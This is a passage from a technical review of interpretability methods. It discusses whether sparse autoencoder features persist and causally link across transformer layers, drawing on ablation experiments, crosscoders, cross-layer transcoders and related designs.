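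However, these activation links don't show that the same feature persists. A link only required two latents to fire together more than eight times as often as expected by chance. An average latent in these SAEs is active on about 0.7% of positions, so two average latents could be linked even if each fired on only about 5.6% of the positions where the other did. Their correlation would be about 0.05, far below the 0.95 required for GPT-2. Each latent's strongest link was usually a much closer match, but very rare latents can get a high score from a single coincidence. The atlas doesn't report how many latents would meet the 0.95 threshold.

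The threshold probably explains part of the gap. In Geneformer's 1,152 dimensions, the best match among 4,608 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.11, so many real matches could fall below 0.7. But a lower threshold may not recover most of them. According to *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, a threshold of 0.4 would still miss 62% of the strong MLP effects in Pythia-160M, compared with 88% at 0.7.

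Geneformer may also differ from language models in how it uses its layers. The atlas lists Geneformer's training task as predicting the next token, but *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* describes a six-layer version trained to fill in missing genes. That task lets each position draw on the whole cell, whereas GPT-2 can use only the preceding text. This difference might make Geneformer's representations change faster between layers, but testing that would require the same measure and threshold for both kinds of model, as well as a second SAE for the same layer of Geneformer. If even two SAEs for one layer had few matching features, the low persistence would reflect the dictionaries more than the model.

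The choice of measure is therefore the best-supported explanation, and the threshold adds to the effect. A real difference between the models is still possible.

### What it means for a feature to persist

Some persistence is expected because each layer changes the residual stream only a little. *Deja Vu* (2023) found that a block's output in the OPT language models is much shorter than the residual stream and nearly perpendicular to it, except in the first layer. If a perpendicular update is a fifth as long as the stream, the cosine between the stream before and after it is 0.98. These changes add up, and after 25 such updates, all perpendicular to one another, the cosine with the starting vector would be 0.61. *OrthoRank* (2025) observed this pattern in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, where neighbouring layers are similar but distant ones are not.

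A high cosine between the residual streams of neighbouring layers doesn't show that individual features persist from one layer to the next. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) attributes these high values to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's hidden vectors to point in similar directions. Suppose 90% of a vector's squared length comes from a component that every token shares. The cosine between two layers could then be 0.9 even if the second layer had replaced everything specific to the token.

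A feature can persist across layers in several ways. The vector that an early layer wrote may still be part of the residual stream. This takes no further computation, and it doesn't mean that any later layer uses the vector. A high decoder cosine is evidence for this kind of persistence. Latents in successive layers may instead keep responding to the same tokens while the direction changes, which a high correlation between their activations would show. The information may also survive only in combination with other information, as when several specialised latents replace a general latent for "evidence". A chain that requires close matches would then end, even though the model still has the information.

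The residual stream changes slowly, so we would expect a close match between layers 14 and 15 even if neither block did anything to the feature. The similar meanings that Balagansky and colleagues found across about five layers may also be due in large part to vectors that stayed in the stream. A weak residual match together with a strong MLP match, as at layer 17 of the particle physics graph, is more informative because it shows where the model may have computed something new.

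## Does the earlier feature in a link bring about the later one?

Removing the most similar earlier latent can stop the later one from activating, and does this far more often than removing a slightly less similar one. Similar directions are therefore some evidence that the earlier latent influences the later one. But this evidence comes from single links and doesn't show that influence travels along a whole chain.

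### Why resemblance is not influence

Suppose a praise latent at layer 14 and a recommendation latent at layer 15 have similar directions and fire on the same tokens. The later latent may be responding to what the earlier one writes. But both may be responding to the word "excellent", whose vector has been in the residual stream since the start of the model. Or the attention block at layer 15 may bring in praise from an earlier sentence, bypassing the layer 14 latent, in which case the later latent could stay active without the earlier one.

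Similarity and causal effect tend to go together. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* compares features whose directions were known with the matching latents of a good SAE and a degraded one. Cosine similarity correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of how specifically removing the latent affected the feature. However, removing one latent with a cosine similarity of 0.92 had no effect because that latent never fired when its feature was present.

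*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effect of removing a latent from one SAE with the effect of removing its match from another. This tests whether the two latents are interchangeable, not whether one influences the other.

### The deactivation experiment

Laptev and colleagues tested links in Gemma 2 2B by removing a latent's matched predecessor and rerunning the model. They picked five random tokens from each of 35 web texts and examined layers 6, 12 and 18. For each token and layer, they sampled up to 25 active latents in the residual stream as targets, 13,106 in all. They looked for each target's predecessors in the previous residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output, and left out targets with no active predecessor.

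To remove a predecessor with activation $a$ and decoder direction $d$, they changed the hidden state $h$ at that token only:

$$h \leftarrow h + (r-1)\,a\,d$$

Setting $r = 0$ removes the predecessor's contribution. Values between 0 and 1 weaken it, and values above 1 strengthen it. Laptev and colleagues then checked the target at the end of the layer, using two measures:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{targets silenced}}{\text{targets with an active predecessor}}, \qquad \text{activation change} = 1 - \frac{z_{\text{new}}}{z_{\text{old}}}$$

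Here $z_{\text{old}}$ and $z_{\text{new}}$ are the target's activations before and after the removal. The activation change is 1 if the target stops activating, 0 if its activation stays the same, and negative if it becomes more active.

The experiment used four ways of choosing predecessors: the most similar latent by decoder cosine, the five most similar together, a random one of those five, and the partner from one-to-one matching. The random pick silenced far fewer targets than the top match. Inactive random picks can't explain this difference, because the success rate only counts active predecessors. One random pick in five is also the top match, so the gap between the top match and the other four is even larger.

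Removing all five top matches gave about the same result as removing only the best one when the predecessors were in the MLP or attention output. The results differed mainly when a target had one predecessor in the residual stream and another in a block. The top five also included many more active predecessors, so using only the best match probably misses some causes. Laptev and colleagues also ran the one-to-one match, but they don't compare it with the other rules in their written conclusions.

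The experiment lacks a useful control, removing an unrelated latent that is active on the same token. Some targets might turn off after almost any disturbance. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in small Pythia models with TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring latents. In 74% to 89% of cases, removing one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE kept. The chance that a particular latent turns off is smaller, but one near the cutoff can turn off just because another latent's score rises above its own.

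Latents in Gemma's SAEs don't compete in this way, because each has its own threshold. But a small change in score can still turn one off. Suppose a target has a threshold of 4 and a score of 4.2. If removing its predecessor lowers the score to 3.9, the target turns off and the activation change is 1, although the score fell by only 7%. Another target with the same threshold might have its score fall from 20 to 5. It would still be active and count as a failure, even though it lost three quarters of its score.

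The predecessor's location also matters. The MLP is the last block in a layer, so removing one of its latents doesn't affect any other block in that layer. The target's score falls by exactly $a\,(e \cdot d)$, where $e$ is the target's encoder row, so one could calculate the result without rerunning the model. Removing a latent from the previous residual stream has the same direct effect, but it also changes the inputs to the layer's attention and MLP blocks.

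Laptev and colleagues found that predecessors in the residual stream had the most influence. Much of this influence may come from vectors that stay in the stream.

### Several predecessors and other routes

Removing one predecessor weakened the target less when other predecessors were also active. A simple example shows why. Suppose a target has a threshold of 4, and its score of 11 is the sum of 6 from a residual latent and 5 from an MLP latent:

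| Removed | Remaining score | Target | Activation change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | Active | 0 |
| Residual latent | 5 | Active | 0.55 |
| MLP latent | 6 | Active | 0.45 |
| Both | 0 | Silent | 1 |

Both latents contribute to the target, but neither is necessary. A test that removes them one at a time would count two failures.

This example assumes that the two predecessors are independent. If the MLP latent depends on the residual latent, removing the residual latent also turns off the MLP latent, and therefore the target. Laptev and colleagues saw signs of this dependence. When a target had predecessors in both the residual stream and a block, removing the residual predecessor turned off the block's latent about as often as it turned off the target completely.

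*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* gives more direct evidence of this dependence in Pythia-160M. In 92% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of a residual latent and an MLP latent, removing the residual latent lowered the MLP latent's activation by at least two standard deviations. These were the most promising pairs, so the figure would be lower for pairs chosen at random.

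In most cases, Laptev and colleagues had to remove all the known predecessors to deactivate the target. Even then, the target often stayed active, which suggests that it had causes the matching missed. These could be less similar latents, information that attention brought from other tokens, or information in the part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

After an MLP latent was removed, a few targets gained a new predecessor in the attention output of the same layer. This is hard to explain as another route, because the attention block runs before the MLP and the removal shouldn't be able to affect it. Laptev and colleagues call this sporadic behaviour, but it may be a measurement error.

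They also varied $r$ to weaken or strengthen the predecessors gradually. As they weakened the predecessors, the target's activation fell nonlinearly, which they interpret as a sign that other routes still carried the information. But thresholds could also make the fall nonlinear, because an activation drops suddenly to zero when its score falls below the threshold. The model's prediction loss rose more when they weakened a target's residual and MLP predecessors together than when they weakened the predecessor of a target that had only a residual one.

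A model can also reach the same final answer by other routes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested GPT-2 on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Each latent tested at layer 9 responded to a particular name and helped predict it. But when fifteen of them were removed at once, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts.

### Self-repair

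A model may also compensate for a missing part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed the output of one attention layer, another attention layer made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation after the removal of single attention heads, on text from across the training distribution, though the effect was imperfect, noisy and varied in size from head to head.

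Self-repair can make a real link look weak. If a later part of the model restores the missing signal, the successor stays active and its predecessor seems not to matter. In a one-hop test, few components could restore the signal before it reaches the successor, and none can when the predecessor is in the MLP output. When the effect has to cross ten layers, many more blocks could restore it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this can happen without a backup switching on. In their account, some parts of the model always counteract a signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposing effect. Suppose an earlier latent adds 10 to a later one's score, while a part that counteracts it subtracts 4. Removing the earlier latent removes both effects, so the score falls by only 6. It would also fall by 6 if nothing counteracted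 the signal but a backup responded to the removal by adding 4.

Distinguishing these explanations requires varying the strength of the signal. A backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, whereas a counterweight should respond steadily throughout. In four language models that judged whether statements were true, Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the signal in the one or two neurons that contributed most to each model's verdict. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded roughly linearly, with 52 acting as counterweights and 16 reinforcing the signal. The team had chosen the 81 for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

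In the counterweight example, the total effect of removing the earlier latent is a fall of 6, while the direct effect is a fall of 10. Treating the total effect as the direct one would be a mistake, and the distinction is important for a chain because a link is a claim about one particular route.

### Skipping a layer

Balagansky and colleagues tested a whole matching at once by using it to replace a layer of Gemma 2 2B. They encoded the residual stream $x^{(t)}$ with the SAE of layer $t$, gave each latent's activation to its partner, and decoded the result with the SAE of layer $t+1$:

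$$\hat{x}^{(t+1)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)}\,P\,f^{(t)}\!\left(x^{(t)}\right) + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)}$$

The rest of the model then ran on this approximation instead of the real residual stream. If features pass through the layer unchanged and the permutation $P$ is right, the approximation should lose little information. Balagansky and colleagues measured the increase in prediction loss and the share of variance explained on 100 samples each of web text, Wikipedia articles and code.

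Before layer 10, the approximation was poor. From layer 10 onwards, it caused only a small increase in loss, and the approximated stream was close to the real one. The increase was smallest on web text. On code, the results got worse again at the last layer.

Their printed formula for explained variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\hat{x}^{(t+1)} - x^{(t+1)}\right)}{\operatorname{Var}\!\left(x^{(t+1)}\right)}$$

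The printed formula gives the unexplained share, since a perfect approximation would score 0. The explained share is 1 minus this value. Balagansky and colleagues treat higher values as better throughout, so presumably only the printed formula is wrong and their results use the explained share.

The small loss after layer 10 is weaker evidence for the links than it seems. For comparison, Balagansky and colleagues reconstructed the residual stream at layer $t$ with that layer's own SAE and used the result as the stream at layer $t+1$, without matching features. This explained more variance than matching did in the early layers and about as much in later layers. In their sparsity test on layers 20 and 21, matching increased the loss more than reusing the layer $t$ reconstruction did.

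The algebra shows why matching has trouble doing better. The difference between the two approximations is

$$\sum_i f_i\left(d_{\pi(i)}^{(t+1)} - d_i^{(t)}\right) + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)} - b_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the partner of latent $i$. The matching method chooses partners to make the differences between directions small. If it found perfect matches, the two approximations would be identical except for the biases. Apart from the biases, matching can therefore win only if the remaining differences reflect what the layer really does to each feature.

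Balagansky and colleagues also tried matching only the closest pairs and decoding all other latents with the SAE of layer $t$. Explained variance generally rose as they made the matching stricter. This supports using distance to judge a link, but the strictest version matches nothing and is almost the same as simple reuse.

In the layer-skipping test, late-layer matches were good enough to replace one dictionary's directions with another's without much damage, which a random permutation could not do. The test doesn't establish that any particular latent causes its partner to fire.

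### Steering along a flow graph

Steering means changing a model's activity to strengthen or weaken some quality of its output. If a flow graph contains the latents through which a model develops a topic, changing them together should work better than changing only the starting latents. Laptev and colleagues tested this by trying to suppress scientific concepts in text generated by Gemma 2 2B.

They started with ten latents, including the particle physics latent from layer 24. One of the ten was in layer 3, and the others were in layers 18 to 24. They built flow graphs from these and kept the latents whose descriptions still fitted the topic. The model then continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, so without steering it would naturally write about science. GPT-4o mini rated each text for coherence and for the presence of the topic. With both ratings on a scale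 from 0 to 1, the combined score was

$$(1 - \text{topic presence}) \times \text{coherence}$$

A text that avoids the topic completely but is only half coherent gets 0.5, the same as a fully coherent text with half the topic left.

Laptev and colleagues compared single-layer steering with cumulative steering, which changes the selected latents in every layer from layer 0 up to a chosen layer. Cumulative steering worked better than single-layer steering, and both worked better than changing only the ten starting latents. Using more latents made the result less sensitive to the strength of the change. In single-layer steering, stronger changes removed more of the topic but worked best in earlier layers.

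They suggest that many small changes disturb the hidden state less than one large change. If the topic disappears early, the remaining layers may also restore normal language. In this case self-repair would help by keeping the text coherent.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of small changes, because cumulative steering also changes more latents and may change the hidden state more in total. Kaneko and colleagues test their own steering method more fairly by adjusting the strengths so that each method they compare shifts the model's output distribution by the same amount. Laptev and colleagues also used only one prompt for this topic and chose latents partly by their descriptions. Science latents chosen by description alone might have worked just as well, even with no links between them.

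Adding a topic without damaging the text was harder. Laptev and colleagues used four latents from layer 12, for anger, mental health, weddings and religion, and asked the model to continue "I think". Cumulative steering usually made the topic stronger but could make the text less coherent. This makes sense if the latents along a chain have similar directions, because the vectors added at successive layers then build up in the residual stream. They tried to limit this by reducing the steering strength from layer to layer. In one version, a latent in layer 20 received 37% of the strength of one in layer 0.

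The flow graphs sometimes led to useful latents in unexpected layers. In a small experiment on promoting research methods as a topic, steering worked best at layer 5, although none of the ten starting latents were there. Laptev and colleagues had not tuned the settings properly, so a different layer might have done better with other steering strengths.

### Testing every hop

Even if each link in a chain passes a deactivation test, the first latent may not affect the last one through the chain. A latent in layer 14 might affect the one in layer 15 on some tokens, while the layer 15 latent affects the one in layer 16 only on others. Or the layer 14 latent might affect the one in layer 17 directly, while the latents between them respond but contribute nothing.

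Removing the first latent and measuring the effect on the last doesn't show how the effect travels, since the measurement includes every route between them. The effects that Kendiukhov mapped in the gene models show which latents depend on one another but not by which route, because each change could spread freely through all later layers.

A stricter test would follow the effect one hop at a time:

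1. Remove the first latent's contribution and record the new activation of the second.
2. Run the model again with the first latent intact. Set only the second latent to its recorded value, keep all other latents in its layer as they were, and record the new activation of the third.
3. Repeat this to the end of the chain, then compare the change in the last latent with its total change when the first latent is removed and everything else is free to respond.

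Suppose removing the first latent lowers the last one's score by 10 in total, but only by 3 through the chain. The chain would account for a small part of the influence. If the chain alone lowered the score by 14, some other route would have to be raising it.

Ahmad and colleagues use nested interventions that come close to one part of this procedure. They change the signal in one place, then measure what a later component contributes in the changed model. Following a chain would require repeating such measurements at every link while also blocking the side routes.

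Blocking those routes is difficult in the residual stream because every later layer can read the vector that the first latent writes. Each rerun also has to preserve the part of the hidden state that the SAE can't reconstruct, or the SAE's error could look like an effect of the chain. Measuring the latents' scores would be better than measuring their activations. In Li's experiments, when a latent entered or left the active set, its activation typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as its score. In a test based on activations, a small change in score that crosses the cutoff could therefore look like a strong influence.

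## Can features be trained to line up across layers?

Researchers can train features to correspond across layers instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards. One SAE can serve every layer, one latent can have a decoder for each layer, or each layer's dictionary can learn to predict the next one's activations. These designs make chains shorter or easier to follow, but each fixes in advance part of what researchers use chains to find out, such as whether a feature persists.

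### One dictionary for every layer

The simplest way to make latents correspond across layers is to use the same latents at every layer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on the residual stream of all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each latent therefore has the same encoder row and decoder direction at every layer, and a chain is the list of layers at which a latent is active on a token.

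Lawson and colleagues found that latents were often active at only one layer for a given token, and that the layer could change from token to token. They had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on at later layers.

To measure the spread, they treated a latent's activations at different layers as weights on the layer numbers and calculated the variance. With $L$ for the layer, $J$ for the latent and $T$ for the token, they used two ratios:

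$$\text{spread over all tokens} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\operatorname{Var}(L)}, \qquad \text{spread on one token} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

The first ratio was between 54% and 88%, and the second was about 1% to 10%. In a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers, the total variance is about 12. Ratios of 70% and 5% would then give a latent a standard deviation of 2.9 layers over all tokens, but only 0.65 layers on a single token. A latent equally active at two neighbouring layers has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one equally active at three has 0.8, so most chains in this dictionary would be very short.

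Chains may be short because a feature's direction changes from layer to layer, so that a latent with a fixed direction stops matching it and another latent takes over. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a learned map that translates each layer's vectors into the coordinates of the last layer. The spread over all tokens fell to between 37% and 41%, while the spread on one token rose. But the spread on one token is divided by the spread over all tokens, so part of its rise may come from the smaller denominator. Translating the coordinates evidently doesn't produce long chains. Competition between latents may also shorten chains, because the SAE keeps only the 32 strongest latents at each layer, and a latent can drop out when others become stronger.

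Kaneko and colleagues tried a looser form of sharing, with one encoder for all layers but a separate decoder for each. In GPT-2 Large, a latent's five strongest counterparts in the next layer accounted for 20.7% of its coupling, compared with 23.1% for ordinary SAEs. The shared encoder also preserved the model's output less well. Giving a latent the same index at every layer therefore doesn't guarantee that it plays the same role in each.

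### Crosscoders

Lawson and colleagues also considered joining the vectors from all layers into one long vector, but dropped the idea because a single set of activations can't show when a feature appears. The crosscoder, a design from the AI company Anthropic, accepts this limitation. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, gave each latent one activation per token, computed from every layer at once, and a separate decoder direction for each layer. If $a^l(x)$ is the model's activity at layer $l$, then

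$$f(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^l\, a^l(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat a^l(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^l\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^l$$

The crosscoder counts a feature as the same if it fires on the same inputs, even when its direction changes. Training penalises each latent's activation multiplied by the sum of its decoder lengths:

$$\sum_i f_i(x) \sum_l \left\| d_i^l \right\|$$

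This penalty favours a decoder of length zero wherever the latent isn't useful, so the remaining lengths (decoder norms) should show where the feature is represented.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer language model. Most latents peaked at one layer and faded before and after it, often so gradually that they had substantial norms at most layers. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted, even between layers where the norms stayed high. A few latents persisted through the whole model while their directions changed rapidly. Matching by decoder cosine would have split these latents into several short chains.

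Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output. Some latents appeared in both places, but their two directions were only weakly related. MLPs may therefore contribute to drift by writing many features along a different direction without changing when they fire.

The main effect on a chain is that it no longer needs links to show that a feature persists across layers. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features persist through five layers and combine into a third, which persists through the last three. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents, ten for the original two features and three for the new one. An ideal crosscoder needs three latents and two links, which describe the computation that combines the original features into the new one.

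At large compute budgets, training a crosscoder took about twice as much computation as training separate SAEs to the same loss.

### Where a crosscoder latent really lives

A large decoder norm at a layer means that the latent helps to reconstruct that layer. It doesn't mean that the layer affects when the latent fires. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the difference in crosscoders trained on eight layers of GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. If $q_l$ is a latent's dependence on layer $l$, they define its coherence as

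$$\frac{\sum_l q_l}{\max_l q_l}$$

This measure is 1 if the latent depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. With decoder norms as $q_l$, the average was above 7. It fell to about 2 when $q_l$ was instead the change in the latent's activation when only layer $l$'s input was set to zero.

Decoder norms alone can therefore make a latent look as if it spans eight layers when its activation depends on about two. The feature may still be present in the other six, since reading one or two layers is enough if all eight contain the same information. But a decoder can also reconstruct other features that usually accompany the feature at another layer. For example, a latent that detects digits at layer 3 could have a large decoder norm at layer 9 because certain other features tend to be present there after a digit. Demou and colleagues found that latents depending on few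 layers mostly captured surface patterns such as digits, while those depending on many captured concepts such as US states.

Their own design, the fmxcoder, builds each latent's weights at all layers from a small set of shared patterns. During training, it also has to reconstruct random layers that have been blanked out of its input. This roughly doubled the second kind of coherence. The gain is weak evidence of better features, because the measure blanks out layers just as training does. Reconstruction error also fell by 25% to 50%, but training minimises that error directly. The latents also became more useful for detecting known properties of the text, which is better evidence because training didn't target this.

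### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder that reads every layer can't show how one layer affects the next, because its activations may already depend on the later layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ the predicted MLP output, then

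$$a^\ell = \operatorname{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A cross-layer transcoder shortens chains in which successive MLPs strengthen the same feature. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with latents at layer 1. In their comparison, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

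Shorter paths also reduce what Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking. If the transcoder at one layer lacks a Copenhagen latent, a chain that has to pass through every layer ends there and can't be traced further back. A latent that writes directly to later layers doesn't need a counterpart at each one.

The cross-layer design isn't always more accurate. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* found little difference in accuracy between the two kinds of transcoder when they replaced an image model's MLPs. But only the cross-layer version could divide a layer's output into contributions from each earlier layer.

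### Attribution graphs and similarity chains

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original in half of the test cases. All the test cases were ones that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

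To study one prompt more closely, Ameisen and colleagues keep the original model's attention patterns and normalisation fixed and add back the transcoder's errors. The replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt. Each latent's score becomes a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the input tokens and the error terms. The contribution of latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

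where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the direct routes between them. These include routes through attention from one token to another. The contributions form an attribution graph, which differs from a chain built on similarity in several ways:

| | Attribution graph | Similarity chain |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One prompt | Text in general |
| Meaning of a link | One latent's estimated contribution to another's score | Resemblance between directions or activations |
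| Model it describes | A replacement model | The original model, through its dictionaries |
| A persistent feature | Often a single latent | One latent per layer |
| Links between tokens | Included | Usually missing |

The graph is therefore better for explaining one answer, and the chain for following a feature across many texts. But a causal link in the graph is only an estimate of what happens in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues removed latents in the original model, the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. The graphs also don't explain why attention moved information from one token to another.

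It is possible to drop the prompt and compare only the weights, as the coupling matrix does. Ameisen and colleagues found that this produced strong connections between latents that never fire together. They call this interference, and it is likely whenever millions of latents share one residual stream. Many of the strongest connections of a latent for naming a game had no clear relation to games. To filter them, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the weight $V_{ij}$ from latent $i$ to latent $j$ by a measure of how active $i$ is when $j$ fires:

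$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\, a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

Many more of the top connections then made sense. But some pairs with tiny weights ranked highly only because they often fired together, and the method handles inhibition poorly.

### When a shorter path skips a real step

In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two groups reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If the interaction does occur in the original model, the cross-layer graph's shorter path is easier to read but leaves out part of the computation.

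The 2026 paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew how it worked. The model takes four inputs and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first MLP detects the differences, and its second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both MLPs perfectly without activating any latents at the second layer. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The toy model itself does depend on its second layer, since removing that layer's only neuron destroys the answer.

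The sparsity penalty helps to explain this. Ameisen and colleagues base it on the length of a latent's decoder vectors concatenated into one. Four decoders of length 1 therefore count as 2, the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. Writing to extra layers thus adds little to the penalty compared with activating new latents there. The crosscoder penalty of Lindsey and colleagues adds the lengths separately, so the same four decoders would count as 4. The researchers suggested trying this for transcoders too, but a reader who had done so on a Qwen 3 model reported little change in how active latents were distributed across layers.

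Language models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In cross-layer graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the predicted token came from latents at layers 0 and 1. With separate transcoders, the total contribution grew steadily with depth.

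This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true steps in these models, and the separate transcoders could be adding steps that don't exist. A feature that persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can also look identical to a shortcut that skips layers 1 to 9. One proposed test is to block the interaction between the layers in the original model. The behaviour should break if the later layer depends on an intermediate result, and survive if the layers only strengthen the same feature independently.

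### Residualized SAEs

Crosscoders merge the repeated appearances of a feature. Residualized SAEs leave out the repetitions. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, first fit a linear map plus a constant from one selected layer to the next. They then train the later layer's SAE only on what the map fails to predict:

$$r^{(m+1)} = h^{(m+1)} - \left(A_m\, h^{(m)} + c_m\right)$$

Here $h^{(m)}$ is the residual stream at the $m$-th selected layer, $A_m$ is the map's matrix and $c_m$ its constant.

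Suppose a praise feature arises at layer 6 of Pythia-1.4B and remains in the residual stream until layer 12. The map can predict it at layer 12, so the SAE there doesn't need a praise latent. In a search for similar latents, the chain would appear to end at layer 6. To follow the feature, one would instead multiply its decoder direction $d$ by the matrices in turn, giving $A_m d$ at the next selected layer, $A_{m+1}A_m d$ at the one after, and so on.

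The latents in later dictionaries should mostly describe what is new, which would help in finding where features begin, but they can miss new features and include old ones. If the model computes a later feature as a weighted sum of earlier ones, the map predicts that feature too, so it is missing from the SAE's input. An old feature that changes nonlinearly can leave a part that the map doesn't predict, which the SAE can then encode.

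Poduval and colleagues compared residualized and ordinary SAEs on four layers of Pythia-1.4B. The residualized SAEs explained 78% to 86% of the variance, less than the 82% to 90% for ordinary ones, but their decoder directions overlapped less. Replacing several layers at once in Gemma 2 9B raised the prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualized SAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones.

The comparison isn't quite at equal sparsity, because a residualized reconstruction of a later layer also uses the active latents from all the earlier selected layers, while an ordinary SAE uses only its own. Residualized SAEs also did worse in some tests. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs with very few active latents preserved the model's predictions better than equally sparse residualized ones when each reconstruction inserted into the model affected the next. Ordinary SAEs were also usually better at removing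 an irrelevant attribute without damaging the information a task needed.

### Sparse-to-sparse learning

Kaneko and colleagues keep a separate dictionary for each layer but train each one to predict which latents will be active in the next layer. Their dictionaries are transcoders between successive states of the residual stream. The encoder turns the vector entering layer $t$ into a sparse code $z^{(t)}$, and the decoder predicts the vector $\hat h^{(t+1)}$ that enters the next layer.

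Training has two phases:

1. **Pretraining.** With 64 active latents, each transcoder learns to predict the next residual vector. The last one learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities.
2. **Backward training.** With only 32 active latents, the last transcoder trains on the output probabilities again. Training then moves back one layer at a time, and each earlier transcoder learns to predict the code of the layer after it.

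In the second phase, the predicted vector passes through the next layer's encoder, and the loss compares the resulting code with the code of the real vector:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \left\| \operatorname{TopK}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)}\,\hat h^{(t+1)} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)}\right) - z^{(t+1)} \right\|^2$$

The next layer's transcoder is already trained and stays fixed, so only the earlier dictionary can adapt. If the two dictionaries were trained together, they could lower the loss by dropping whatever is hard to predict. The earlier dictionary may still lose features that don't help predict the next code, so dictionaries trained this way could make features seem more persistent than they are.

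The design also makes the coupling matrix easier to interpret. A sparse-to-sparse decoder predicts the next layer's vector, so the matrix, unlike the one for ordinary SAEs, includes an approximation of what the model does between the layers.

Kaneko and colleagues tested the method on three sizes of GPT-2, three Pythia models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The table below gives the results for GPT-2 Large. The first column is the average share of a latent's coupling that goes to its five strongest counterparts. $R^2$ is the share of variance in the next layer's scores that a linear regression predicts from the current layer's scores. The last column shows how much the model's output probabilities change when the method's prediction or reconstruction replaces one layer's vector, so lower is better.

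| Method | Top-five share | $R^2$ | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.231 | 0.313 | 0.088 |
| Transcoder | 0.295 | 0.361 | 0.075 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.327 | 0.345 | 0.049 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.067 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.424 | 0.060 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.545 | 0.600 | 0.046 |

An end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the model's output as well as its activity. It nearly matched sparse-to-sparse learning on the last measure and slightly beat it on Pythia-410M, but sparse-to-sparse learning was clearly ahead on the top-five share in all eight models.

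### The resulting trajectories

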